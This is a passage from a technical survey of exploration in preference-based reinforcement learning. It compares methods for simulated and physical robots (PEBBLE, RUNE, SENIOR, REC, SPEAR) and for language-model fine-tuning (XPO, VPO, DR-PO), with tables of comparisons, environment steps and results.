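Larian and colleagues also choose environments, but they assume a teacher who knows the true reward. The teacher first picks layouts that together cover as many feature differences as possible, then picks the feedback within them. In a grid world with 50 layouts, ten of them reserved for testing, comparisons from about six well-chosen layouts were enough for the learner to lose no reward in the test layouts. When the same number of questions came from randomly picked layouts, the learner lost much more, even though it saw slightly more layouts (about seven on average). A real learner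 would have to choose layouts without knowing the reward.

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the learner chooses which environment to learn from, although it learns from expert demonstrations instead of comparisons. Demonstrations in an environment cannot reveal the reward at a state that is unreachable there, because that reward has no effect on the expert's behaviour. The learner first requests demonstrations in each available environment in turn. Once its estimate is reliable enough, it picks the environment that would add most to what it knows, using a rule that reduces to greedy D-optimal design in a simple case.

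After n rounds, the loss in the worst of the available environments is at most proportional to 1/n, ignoring logarithms, and this rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In experiments, the method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In an environment outside the available set, some error can remain no matter how many demonstrations are used, and the same should be true of comparisons.

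## Exploration bonuses in simulated robot tasks

In many robot experiments, the learner has rollout-only access to a simulator, with no model of the environment and no stored recordings. A person or a program compares short clips of its behaviour. To make the clips more varied, researchers add a bonus to the reward when behaviour is unfamiliar or uncertain.

### Clips that start in different places

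In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained neural networks on comparisons between clips, each one to two seconds long, from simulated robot tasks and Atari games. An earlier method, by Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2012), assumed that the learner could reset the system to any state, so both trajectories in a comparison could start from the same one. Christiano and colleagues do not assume this, and their clips generally begin in different states. In environments as complex as theirs, a state picked at random usually cannot occur.

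This means that a clip can now win a comparison because of where it started. A robot that is already running and begins to stumble may cover more ground in a second than one that is getting up from the floor, even if the second robot is choosing better actions. PPS could not use such a comparison, because it treats each answer as a vote between two actions. A learner that fits a reward can use it, because the answer still indicates that running is worth more than lying on the floor, and reinforcement learning can then find which actions lead to running.

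Clips that start from different situations are also harder for people to compare. Christiano and colleagues told their contractors to ignore how the agent got into its situation, including how many lives it had left, and to judge only what happened in the clip. If a clip began after the agent had died, the contractors were to treat it as average play.

With 700 human answers per task, the method nearly matched reinforcement learning that used the true reward in eight simulated robot tasks. For seven Atari games, the researchers used 5,500 answers and 50 million steps per game, with mixed results. The learner never got past the first level of Qbert, but in the driving game Enduro it beat a standard algorithm trained on the game's own score. Enduro shows that human answers can make exploration easier. Random play rarely overtakes another car, so a beginner learns little from the score, but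 people tended to prefer clips that showed any progress towards overtaking.

The timing of the comparisons mattered too. A quarter of those in the robot tasks, and 500 of the 5,500 in each Atari game, showed clips from an untrained policy. When Christiano and colleagues collected every comparison at the start of training, the results were poor. In Pong, the learner sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. REGIME can collect all its comparisons in one batch because it has already explored everything that policies can easily reach, whereas an untrained policy has explored very little.

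### Exploring before the first question

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SPEAR*, describe the difficulty as a bootstrapping paradox. The learner needs a reward to produce behaviour worth comparing, but it can only learn the reward from comparisons of such behaviour. Lee, Smith and Abbeel (2021), in *PEBBLE*, address this with a short exploration phase before the first question. During this phase, the learner tries to maximise the entropy of the states it visits,

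H = −E[log p(s)],

where p(s) is the probability density of its visits. The entropy is high when the visits are spread widely.

The learner does not know p, but it can estimate it from distances. Suppose it has visited N states, each described by q numbers, and r is the distance from a state s to its k-th nearest neighbour among them. A ball of radius r around s contains about k of the N states, and its volume grows as r^q. The density at s is therefore roughly proportional to k/(N r^q), so −log p(s) equals q log r plus a constant. States with distant neighbours add most to the entropy, and PEBBLE accordingly rewards the learner with

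r_int(s) = log ‖s − s⁽ᵏ⁾‖,

where s⁽ᵏ⁾ is the k-th nearest neighbour of s. Doubling the distance always adds 0.69 to this bonus. As the learner returns to a region, the neighbours move closer and the bonus falls.

*B-Pref* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a benchmark for such methods, describes the whole procedure. The learner first explores with the entropy bonus alone, for 10,000 steps in PEBBLE. Starting from the policy and recordings of this first phase, it then alternates between sessions of questions and ordinary training on the fitted reward. After each session, PEBBLE recalculates the reward of every recorded step so old experience remains useful.

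Unlike reward-free exploration, 10,000 steps of this kind don't guarantee coverage. They are meant to make the first clips varied enough for people to judge. On three simulated walking and running tasks, PEBBLE matched training on the true reward with 1,400 comparisons. Preference PPO, a new version of Christiano and colleagues' method, used 2,100 comparisons and still did worse than PPO trained on the true reward.

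### Exploring where the reward is uncertain

PEBBLE drops its bonus once the questions begin. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, add another one, RUNE, for the rest of training. Their learner fits three reward networks to the same answers, each from a different random start, and trains its policy on

r_total(s, a) = mean of the predictions + β_t × standard deviation of the predictions.

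The weight β_t starts at 0.05 and shrinks by a fixed proportion at every step. Liang and colleagues tried three rates, and at the middle one the weight halves about every 7,000 steps.

Suppose the three networks predict rewards of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 for one action, and all predict 0.51 for another. The first action has a lower mean, but the initial bonus raises its total to about 0.52, so the learner favors it. A bonus this small changes the choice only when the mean predicted rewards are close.

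The entropy bonus depends only on where the learner has been, while RUNE's bonus depends on how much the reward networks' predictions differ. A robot arm that waves in an empty corner for the first time gets an entropy bonus, but gets nothing from RUNE if the networks agree that waving there is worthless. A gripper that has touched a door handle a thousand times still gets RUNE's bonus if the preferences collected so far leave the value of touching it unclear. RUNE's disadvantage is that the networks can agree on a wrong prediction, especially for states that haven't appeared in any comparison.

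Liang and colleagues compared RUNE with three novelty bonuses on simulated robot-arm tasks. One used the entropy bonus throughout training, another rewarded states that a learned dynamics model predicted badly, and the third rewarded states for which learned dynamics models' predictions differed. All four helped PEBBLE learn in fewer steps, and RUNE helped most.

RUNE also had a higher final success rate than PEBBLE for the same number of comparisons. With 500 comparisons, the rate rose from 80% to 100% for closing a door and from 86% to 99% for closing a window. With 5,000, it rose from 66% to 80% for unlocking a door. But there were only five runs per task. PEBBLE's 80% at closing the door has a standard deviation of 40 points, which is what four perfect runs and one complete failure would give, so the improvement to 100% may be due to a single run.

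### Exploring near what people have judged

Uncertainty about the reward can also be high in places that don't matter for the task. Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SENIOR*, use a bonus based on where the gripper has been:

g(p) = f_P(p) / f_E(p).

Here f_P(p) is the density of gripper positions near p in data sampled from the stored comparisons, and f_E(p) is the density near p in the learner's recent exploration. The method treats f_P as a sign of what people favour. If 10% of the positions in the comparisons are close to a lock but only 1% of the recent ones are, the ratio f_P/f_E there is 10. The learner rescales the ratios to lie between 0 and 1 and adds them to the fitted reward with a shrinking weight.

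In the door-locking task, this bonus had concentrated exploration around the lock by 200,000 steps, whereas exploration with RUNE was not clearly concentrated there. But the bonus cannot lead the learner to entirely new positions, because a position that appears in no comparison has a density near zero in f_P. On the ten-step lock, the bonus would therefore give the learner no reason to try the last few steps.

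SENIOR also changes how the learner picks questions. It first keeps pairs of clips in which the gripper moves a lot, then chooses pairs in which the direction of movement differs between the two clips, because people find these easier to compare. Ni and colleagues added the combination to PEBBLE and to MRN, a method that also adjusts the reward according to how well the resulting value function fits the preferences. They tested it on six robot-arm tasks with 250 or 1,000 comparisons each.

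| Method | Average success at 500,000 steps | Average success at 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| PEBBLE | 48% | 53% |
| PEBBLE with RUNE | 56% | 60% |
| PEBBLE with SENIOR | 76% | 86% |
| MRN | 50% | 54% |
| MRN with RUNE | 59% | 70% |
| MRN with SENIOR | 88% | 97% |

MRN with SENIOR did better after 500,000 steps than any method without SENIOR did after a million. The questions stopped after 125,000 to 500,000 steps, depending on the task, so training continued without new answers for at least half of each run.

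### A drone that stops at half a flip

In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a small quadrotor to fly repeated vertical loops. Exploration is difficult because agents often get no further than an initial half-flip. Their method, REC, starts with the entropy bonus, as PEBBLE does, and afterwards adds random positive noise to the predicted reward. This noise is typically larger where the reward networks disagree, and averages about 0.8 standard deviations, compared with the 0.05 at which RUNE starts. REC also accounts for the disagreement when it fits the reward, and before each refit it resets the network that predicted the newest answers worst.

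The next table shows the results of adding these parts one at a time. Each score is the best reward reached in training with 1,000 comparisons answered by a program, averaged over three runs.

| Method | Drone | Simulated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Preference PPO | 239 | 719 |
| + disagreement in the fit | 281 | 778 |
| + exploration noise | 154 | 829 |
| + resets (full REC) | 382 | 815 |
| PPO on the hand-written reward | 432 | 931 |

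Merk and colleagues write that adding the noise gave one of the largest individual gains in both tasks, but the drone's score fell by almost half when they added it and recovered only with the resets. This may be because a large bonus only helps if the disagreement between networks reflects real uncertainty, which the resets are meant to maintain. However, the standard deviations for the three incomplete versions of the method range from 158 to 187, so three runs are too few to settle the question.

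The trained policies also flew a real 220-gram drone without further training. They had learned the loop and a vertical figure of eight from a person's answers, without a hand-written reward for either.

### Comparisons and steps side by side

The following table gives both costs for each experiment where both are reported. The step counts cover the whole run, except those marked with an asterisk, which are calculated from the schedule of questions and stop at the last question.

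| Experiment | Comparisons | Environment steps | Steps per comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, each Atari game | 5,500 | 50 million | 9,100 |
| Christiano and colleagues, keeping level with cars in Enduro | 1,300 | 4 million frames | 3,100 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, walking and running | 1,400 | 200,000–400,000* | 140–290 |
| Lee and colleagues, PEBBLE, robot arm | 2,500–50,000 | 94,000–1.9 million* | 38 |
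| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, walking | 2,000 | 200,000–300,000* | 100–150 |
| Lee and colleagues, B-Pref, robot arm | 20,000 | 1 million* | 50 |
| Liang and colleagues, RUNE, closing a door | 1,000 | 200,000* | 200 |
| Liang and colleagues, RUNE, opening a drawer | 10,000 | 1 million* | 100 |
| Ni and colleagues, SENIOR, robot arm | 250–1,000 | 1 million | 1,000–4,000 |
| Merk and colleagues, REC, walker | 1,000 | 4 million | 4,000 |
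| Merk and colleagues, REC, drone | 1,000 | 30 million | 30,000 |

The researchers chose these budgets in advance, so the ratios reflect how much they were willing to use rather than the minimum needed. They were willing to use many steps because simulated steps take little time. An Atari run of 50 million steps represents about 39 days of play, but Christiano and colleagues finished it in about a day on one rented machine, for roughly $25. They estimated that the labour for 5,000 answers cost about $36. If a simulated drone step lasts a fiftieth of a second, as often as the real drone receives commands, 30 million steps represent about a week of continuous flight.

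In most of these experiments the answers took almost no time either, because a program computed them from a known reward. The program can rank two failed attempts by which came slightly closer to success. B-Pref uses tasks whose rewards change gradually, because sparse rewards would have added a separate exploration problem. Results on these tasks are therefore weak evidence about environments like the ten-step lock, where every failed attempt earns the same reward.

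A program's answers can also differ from a person's. In B-Pref, flipping 10% of the answers often led to much worse policies. In the drone experiment, the person who wrote the reward also compared clips by eye, and agreed with the reward in only 61% of the pairs that were not ties. Giving 1,000 usable answers took this person 4 hours and 43 minutes, including the training between questions.

### Better exploration or better questions?

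Exploration determines which clips exist, and query selection picks among them. To separate their effects, an experiment has to vary one while holding the other fixed.

Rules for choosing questions have had mixed results on their own. Christiano and colleagues found that asking about the clips their networks disagreed on most gave worse results on some tasks than asking at random. With PEBBLE, choosing uncertain pairs helped a four-legged robot learn to walk but made no difference on easier tasks such as the two-legged walker. In B-Pref, picking pairs that covered the recorded states as widely as possible was no better than picking at random. Spreading questions evenly over clips that already exist does not seem to replace exploration.

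Adding PEBBLE's exploration phase made the four-legged robot learn faster and end with a better policy. It also improved Preference PPO on two of the three walking and running tasks. PPO doesn't reuse old recordings, so that gain must have come from a better starting policy, better first questions, or both.

An exploration bonus can raise the success rate by speeding up training, even if it doesn't improve the fitted reward. Liang and colleagues therefore also measured how far the fitted reward was from the true one. RUNE brought it closer, and did so sooner, with the same number of comparisons. This is more direct evidence than the success rate that exploration can make each answer more useful.

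Removing either query selection or the exploration bonus made SENIOR worse, although each alone still beat plain MRN. Query selection contributed most to locking the door, and the exploration bonus particularly helped with pressing a handle. Wu and colleagues report separate results for query selection and exploration in SPEAR, where a vision-language model compares pairs of images. To explore, the learner first trains on a rough reward function that the model wrote using measurable distances, such as that between gripper and handle. When this reward stops rising, the learner switches to the reward function fitted to the comparisons. From then on, a random policy also controls parts of its episodes, less often as training continues.

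| What changed | Version | Success halfway | Success at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | Random | 1% | 14% |
| | Most uncertain | 3% | 21% |
| | Most likely to get an answer | 22% | 70% |
| | Uncertain and likely to get an answer | 58% | 81% |
| Exploration | Ordinary random actions | 2% | 25% |
| | With random stretches | 26% | 74% |
| | With the rough reward first | 40% | 67% |
| | With both | 93% | 88% |

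In these tests, a program imitated how often vision-language models decline to answer or make mistakes. Both parts made a large difference, but the questions probably matter more here than they would if a person answered them. When five such models compared nearly identical images, they declined 76% of the time, and only 62% of their answers were right. For the most distinct images, they declined 28% of the time and were almost always right when they answered. Most images look alike early in training, so exploration also reduces wasted questions.

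Better questions can in turn reduce the amount of interaction needed. In a drawer-opening test of SPEAR without the rough reward, choosing questions well reduced the number needed to reach a 30% success rate from 1,640 to 960. Because SPEAR uses 40 questions every 10,000 steps, this reduces the number of steps from about 410,000 to 240,000.

### One second per step

SPEAR also learned on a physical robot arm, without a simulator. It needed 18,200 steps and 720 comparisons to learn to open a drawer, 16,600 steps and 660 comparisons to open a window, and 12,600 steps and 500 comparisons to push a ball. That is about 25 steps per comparison, far fewer than in most of the simulated experiments.

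Each step took about a second, so the drawer task took more than five and a half hours, including five-second pauses between episodes. At ten seconds each, a person could have made all 720 comparisons in two hours. The vision-language model made the comparisons instead, but someone still had to put the drawer back by hand between the roughly 360 episodes.

At this speed, PEBBLE's 10,000 steps of exploration would take nearly three hours before the first question, and a million steps of SENIOR would take over 11 days. Ni and colleagues trained their policies in simulation and then tested them on a real arm, where the best one opened a door in 85% of attempts.

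Step counts also don't measure the risk of exploring on hardware. According to *OHP-RL* (2026), unsafe exploration can strain a robot or leave it in a state it cannot recover from. Wu and colleagues' robot arm pushed too hard against objects, so they confined it to a safe region and subtracted a small penalty whenever an obstacle blocked a movement. Bonuses for novelty or for disagreement between reward networks don't account for damage, so a robot exploring with them needs such limits from the first step.

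## Language models, where any text can be written down

Unlike a robot arm, a language model that answers a single question has no physical environment to wait for or reset. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) describes text generation as a Markov decision process in which the state is the prompt plus the text so far, and each action adds one token (a word or part of a word). The next state is the current state with that token appended, so the learner knows every transition in advance. Anyone can write a complete reply, or cut one off partway and let the model continue it.

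The learner can therefore write down any trajectory in principle, but it still has to find ones worth comparing. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^470 possible 100-token replies, and nearly all of them are gibberish. As with the lock's combination, someone has to know a good reply already to write it down.

### Waiting for a good reply

In most of this work, the model itself generates the replies. If it produces a good reply to some prompt with probability p, it takes 1/p samples on average to see one. At p = 0.0001, that is 10,000 samples, and a 95% chance of seeing at least one good reply takes about 30,000. A model can have a probability this small without being bad at the task. If a reply has 87 tokens and the model gets each one right 90% of the time, it gets the whole reply right about once in 10,000 attempts.

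People need about 14 hours to judge 10,000 replies in pairs, at ten seconds for each of the 5,000 comparisons. When a program can identify a good reply, as is sometimes possible in mathematics, for example, nobody has to read the other 9,999. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025) describes the usual approach to exploration as passive, because it relies only on the randomness of the model's own sampling and may never try the best reply if its probability is small.

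Training normally keeps the model close to where it started. The learner maximises the expected reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy π has moved from the starting model, π_ref. For a reply y with reward r(y), the best policy under this objective is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · e^(r(y)/β).

With β = 0.1, one additional unit of reward makes a reply about 22,000 times more likely relative to the others. A reply that starts with a probability of 0.01% and earns 1 more than every alternative ends at 69%. So a low starting probability matters little once the learner knows the rewards, though it does make them harder to learn.

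Xie and colleagues prove this for direct preference optimization (DPO), which fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. It rearranges the formula above into

β log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) = r(y) − V,

where V is the same for every reply to a prompt, and puts the left side into the Bradley–Terry model in place of the reward. In the proof there are only two replies, and the starting model rarely gives the better one. With a probability that does not shrink with β, a learner that samples both replies from its current policy loses at least 1/8 in every round for e^(1/(8β))/2 rounds. That is about 260 rounds at β = 0.02 and 134,000 at β = 0.01. According to Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, the best values for InstructGPT, an early model trained this way, lay in this range.

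### A bonus for unfamiliar replies

Exploratory Preference Optimization (XPO) changes one line of DPO. In each round the learner draws one reply from its current policy and one from the starting model, gets a comparison, and refits the policy. Unlike in DPO, the fit also lowers the probability of the replies the starting model has produced so far, which moves probability towards other text.

This amounts to optimism about the reward. In the rearranged formula, if a reply's reward stays the same but the policy gives it a lower probability, V must be higher. V measures how much reward the best policy could get from the prompt, so the extra term favours policies that imply better replies exist elsewhere. The learner finds those replies if they exist, and otherwise the next comparisons correct the estimate.

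XPO finds a policy within ε of the best after a number of rounds proportional to

C · e^(4R)/ε²,

leaving out logarithms, the complexity of the policy class and some smaller factors in the reward range R. C is the coverability from the theory of resets, applied here to whole replies. It depends on how varied the candidate policies are and not on whether the starting model covers them, so it can stay small where passive sampling needs exponentially many rounds.

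In a modest test of this, Xie and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model in three large batches, with another model supplying the preferences. The model trained with XPO scored 29.4 on the chat benchmark AlpacaEval 2 and 27.2 on Arena-Hard, compared with 27.3 and 24.9 for the same procedure without the bonus. Separate runs can differ by 3 to 4 points, so the gain may be chance. A model from earlier work, trained by comparing the best and worst of eight replies to each prompt, scored 31.7 and 23.1 but needed four times as many generated replies.

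### Which two replies to compare

Li and Yan show that optimism can fail because of how the second reply is chosen. They first analyse VPO, a method by Cen and colleagues that draws both replies from the current policy. VPO's bonus favours a large lead over a fixed comparison policy, called the calibration policy.

Suppose there are three replies, a good one that earns 1 and two bad ones that earn 0, and the calibration policy mostly gives the good one. If the first round compares the two bad replies, the learner knows nothing about the good one. The most optimistic guess is then that the good reply earns nothing and a bad one earns the maximum, because this gives the next policy the largest possible lead over the calibration policy. The next policy gives the good reply a probability of at most e^(−R/β), so the learner compares the two bad replies again, which doesn't reduce its uncertainty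 about how either compares with the good one.

With a probability of at least 16%, this continues for e^(R/β)/2 rounds, with a loss of at least 1/2 in each. For R = 1, that is about 11,000 rounds at β = 0.1 and 243 million at β = 0.05. The starting model in this example gives each reply a probability of one third, so a learner that kept sampling from it would find the good reply almost immediately.

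An obvious fix is to draw the second reply from the fixed comparison policy, as XPO does with the starting model. Li and Yan's second example shows the drawback. A poor reply has a reward of 0, a good one 8 and the best one 10, and the starting model almost always gives the poor one. The best reply loses to the poor one about once in 22,000 comparisons, and the good reply about once in 3,000. After 1,000 comparisons each, both would probably have won every time. If people compared the two directly, the best reply would win 88% of the time, and about ten comparisons would usually be enough to show that it is better.

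Li and Yan prove that if the starting model gives each of the two better replies a probability of q, the learner's loss can stay at 0.01 or more for as many rounds as the smaller of 1/q and e^R/2. With q = 0.0001 and R = 10, that is 10,000 rounds. This result is weaker than the first because the proof guarantees it only with a probability of 1/64. However, the loss of 0.01 understates the problem, since a policy that cannot distinguish the two replies loses about 1 per round when β is small. The result also requires a fixed comparison policy, whereas Xie and colleagues' guarantee covers other choices, such as drawing the second reply from a randomly chosen earlier policy.

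In Li and Yan's own method, each comparison sets a reply from the newest policy against one from the policy before it, and the bonus measures the lead over the current policy. RPO pairs its policies in the same way. In the second example, both policies soon stop giving the poor reply, so the learner begins to compare the two better ones with each other. The total regret over T rounds grows as

T^((β+1)/(β+2)),

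multiplied by factors that are polynomial in the reward range and the number of replies. At β = 0 this is the familiar √T, and halving the average regret takes four times as many rounds. At β = 0.02 it takes 4.06 times as many, and at β = 1 eight times. A poor starting model adds a factor of (1/q)^β, which for q = 0.0001 is only 1.2 at β = 0.02 but 10,000 at β = 1. Li and Yan conjecture that a method can avoid the exponential factors only by accepting the slower rate in T.

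The analysis covers a finite list of replies to a single prompt, and the regret grows with the square of the number of replies. At β = 0, the number of rounds needed to reach a given average regret therefore grows with the fourth power of the number of replies. The guarantee is useless for a list of 10^470 replies, so the result shows which pairs to compare but not how to search through text.

### Raising the standard in stages

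Chen and colleagues replace a weak comparison model at intervals. This works because a learner can improve on a weak opponent without knowing exactly how good its own replies are. Suppose the opponent's reply scores 5 below the best reply, so the best reply beats it 99.3% of the time. If the learner finds a reply that wins 90% of the time, that reply must score 2.2 above the opponent's. Reaching a 90% win rate takes far fewer comparisons than distinguishing 99.3% from 99.9%. The new reply becomes the next opponent, and the process repeats. About R intervals are enough, and the total number of comparisons grows as R⁷/ε².

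| Method | Source of the second reply | Growth of the bound with the reward range R |
|---|---|---|
| VPO | Current policy | Exponential in R/β, and unavoidable for this method |
| XPO | Starting model | e^(4R) |
| Chen and colleagues | Earlier policy, replaced at intervals | R⁷ |
| Li and Yan | Previous policy | Polynomial |

At R = 5, e^(4R) is 485 million and R⁷ is 78,000. In practice, the methods performed similarly. After three rounds of training, Chen and colleagues' model beat the starting model on 73.3% of held-out prompts, XPO's on 73.0% and plain DPO's on 72.4%. Three rounds may be too few for the exponential factor to matter. Both exploring methods also produced slightly longer replies.

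A separate test used plain DPO and changed only the source of the second reply. When both replies came from the latest policy, the win rate against the starting model rose from 87.0% in the second round to 91.2% in the third. When one reply came from the starting model, the win rate rose from 86.8% to 89.4%, and the distribution of rewards hardly changed between the two rounds. This fits the explanation that a policy learns little from comparisons with a model it nearly always beats.

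### More replies for each question

Generating a reply takes no physical interaction, but it takes computing time. Chen and colleagues left out part of their bonus because it required generating new replies at every training step, which they found extremely slow. For a language model, the number of generated replies is the natural measure of how much interaction a method uses.

A learner can ask fewer questions by generating extra replies. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) generated 16 replies to each prompt and asked about only one pair. It trained 100 small networks that each predicted which reply would win, and chose the pair on which the predictions varied most. For a prompt that asked whether a comment about drinking water was positive or negative, the most useful pair was "positive" and "Neutral." and the least useful was "Positive." and "Positive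 sentiment."

This method needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to match a standard one that used 200,000. The standard method collected all its comparisons from the starting model before training, while the new one updated the policy after every 64, so the reduction comes from both the updates and the choice of pairs. A reward model trained on real human feedback judged each pair. Asghari and colleagues expect a thousandfold reduction at a million comparisons, but they are extrapolating well beyond their data.

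The reduction in generated replies was much smaller. For each comparison, the new method generated 16 replies to choose the pair and another 16, on a new prompt, to train the policy, so 20,000 comparisons took about 640,000 replies. The standard method generated two replies for each comparison and two more for training, but it needed about 200,000 comparisons, which took about 800,000 replies.

Choosing among 16 replies also does little to find rare ones. If a good reply has a probability of 0.0001, the chance that it is among the 16 is 0.16%.

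### What the starting model almost never says

*Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu, 2026) works out what a small p implies for reinforcement learning in general. In its setting, each prompt has one correct answer of N tokens, with k options for each token, and a reward query reveals only whether a complete answer is right. The model learns weights for fixed features. All the counts below also contain a factor that depends on how clearly those features separate the right token from the wrong ones.

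Suppose the starting model gives the right answer with probability at least α on the prompts that matter, and the learner must reduce its error to ε. If it tries one answer per prompt, it needs about 1/(αε) prompts, which is a million for α = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01. If it can try several answers to the same prompt, it first tries its own current answer, and if that is wrong, it samples from a mixture of the starting model and random text until it finds the right one. It then needs about 1/ε = 100 prompts and 1/α + 1/ε = 10,100 reward queries. 1/α and 1/ε add instead of multiplying because the learner has to search only when its current answer is wrong, which becomes rarer as it learns.

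The barrier appears on prompts where the starting model does no better than random typing. Suppose N = 20, k = 10, and 2% of prompts are like this, while α is at least 0.0001 on the rest. Reaching an overall error of 3% takes on the order of 10,000 queries. Reaching 1% requires progress on the hard prompts, where the bound is k^N, or 10^20 queries. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that no learner with access to the starting model can do substantially better in the worst case. More supervised training beforehand does not generally help, because a model trained on enough examples to avoid the problem already has the low error that reinforcement learning was meant to achieve.

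If the learner can check its answer after every token, the search shrinks from k^N attempts to about N × k, which is 200 in the example. Seeing where each attempt failed shortened the search on the ten-step lock in a similar way.

Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu observed the barrier in a synthetic task with answers of 128 tokens. On four of the 32 types of prompt, the starting model's probability of a correct answer was below 10^−12. That probability stayed near zero through 4,000 training steps when only complete answers earned a reward, but rose when each token earned one. They also compared a version of the Qwen3-8B model before and after reasoning training on 500 mathematics problems, and found some problems that neither version solved. This evidence is weaker, because they sampled only 64 answers per problem, and a model that is right once in 10,000 attempts would fail all 64 more than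 99% of the time.

The proof concerns right-or-wrong rewards, so it does not carry over directly to comparisons. A person may be able to say which of two wrong solutions is closer to correct, much as people rewarded any progress towards overtaking in Enduro, and such answers could guide the search as checking each token does. If people judge only whether the final answer is correct, two wrong answers are equally bad and comparing them gives no information. The bound on queries also applies to a reward model that has already learned to recognise the right answer, but the exponential number of attempts then takes computing time and no further human answers.

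### Starting in the middle of a reply

A model can get past a beginning it is unlikely to write by starting from existing text. In *Dataset Reset Policy Optimization for RLHF*, Chang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) first fit a reward model to a fixed set of comparisons. They then start each training episode with a reset, which means cutting off a randomly chosen stored reply at a random point and giving the partial text to the current policy to finish. The reward model scores the result, and a standard algorithm such as PPO updates the policy.

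In the earlier example of an 87-token reply with a 90% chance of getting each token right, a model that starts from the prompt succeeds once in 10,000 attempts. If it is given the first 67 tokens of a correct reply, it has only 20 left to write and succeeds 12% of the time. It can learn the ending first, then start from earlier points as it improves.

Chang and colleagues tested the method, DR-PO, on summaries of Reddit posts, where the stored replies were summaries written by people. GPT-4 preferred DR-PO's summaries to the human ones 70.2% of the time, compared with 62.3% for PPO started from the prompt and 52.6% for DPO. PPO and DR-PO used the same reward model, so DR-PO's gain of about eight points over PPO required no additional comparisons. In a single run of each version, the win rate was 60.7% for plain PPO, 61.7% when a quarter of the episodes started from partial summaries, 66.5%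 when half did and 68.5% when all did.

DR-PO is guaranteed to do at most ε worse than any policy whose replies the stored data cover. The number of comparisons it needs grows with the largest ratio between how often that policy gives a reply and how often that reply appears in the data. If the better policy always gives a reply that makes up 0.01% of the data, this ratio is 10,000, so rare good replies increase the number of comparisons needed too. As ε shrinks, the number of generated continuations grows faster than the number of comparisons. It grows as 1/ε⁴, as it did for RPO with its training routine, because the number of training rounds and the number of continuations per round each grow as 1/ε².

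### When somebody else writes part of the text

All of this assumes that the model writes everything after the prompt. When an agent books a train ticket, it writes a search request and a website answers with times and prices. The learner can still write any request, but the website determines the answer. A made-up transcript in which the site offers a seat for £10 may show something that never happens, like a lock that opens after a wrong action.

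Resuming a trajectory from the middle also becomes harder. Feeding a stored transcript to the model restores the text but not the state of the website, where someone else may have bought the seat. The kind of access depends on what the model is interacting with. A program running in a sandbox can often return to a saved state, which gives reset access, whereas a live website allows only rollouts. A second language model can play the part of a customer, but the learner then relies on a learned model of the environment and is affected by its errors.

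For systems that cannot return to a state, such as real robots, Chang and colleagues suggest running the starting policy up to some step and then switching to the policy being trained. This should also work for a website, but it adds the steps before the switch to every episode and does not return to a particular state.

Random responses also undermine the formula behind DPO and XPO. Suppose two runs are identical until the site responds to the agent's final request, confirming the booking in one and crashing in the other. A person prefers the first run. But π(y)/π_ref(y) contains only the probabilities of the agent's actions, which are the same in both runs, so the formula gives both the same reward. For this reason, Xie and colleagues restrict their guarantee to deterministic transitions, and they believe DPO's objective would need to be modified for random ones. A separate reward model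 that takes the whole transcript as input can give the two runs different rewards.

Generating many candidates for each question also takes much longer. Suppose a booking involves 30 pages at two seconds each, so one run lasts a minute. With two runs per question, 1,000 comparisons require 33 hours of browsing. With 16 candidates per question, as in Asghari and colleagues' method, they require 11 days, unless many copies of the site can run in parallel. If a person needs a minute to compare two transcripts, the comparisons take 17 hours of that person's time in either case. On a live site, the additional candidates might also make 14 unwanted bookings for each question.

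Asghari and colleagues leave multi-turn conversations and agents to future work, and Chen and colleagues do the same for conversations. In both settings, an action may have consequences only much later, so Asghari and colleagues suggest adding a value model, from work by Marklund and Van Roy, that predicts the reward still to come. Their graphs count only comparisons, so in these settings they would leave out the runs in the environment. PSPL's count of rounds includes those runs, but its theory needs a finite set of states, which the web does not have.

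When a language model's conversation partner is human, producing and comparing trajectories both take people's time. If each conversation lasts five minutes and a judge needs one minute to compare two conversations, each comparison takes eleven minutes of human time, ten of which are spent producing the trajectories. A conversation that nobody judges still takes five minutes of the partner's time.
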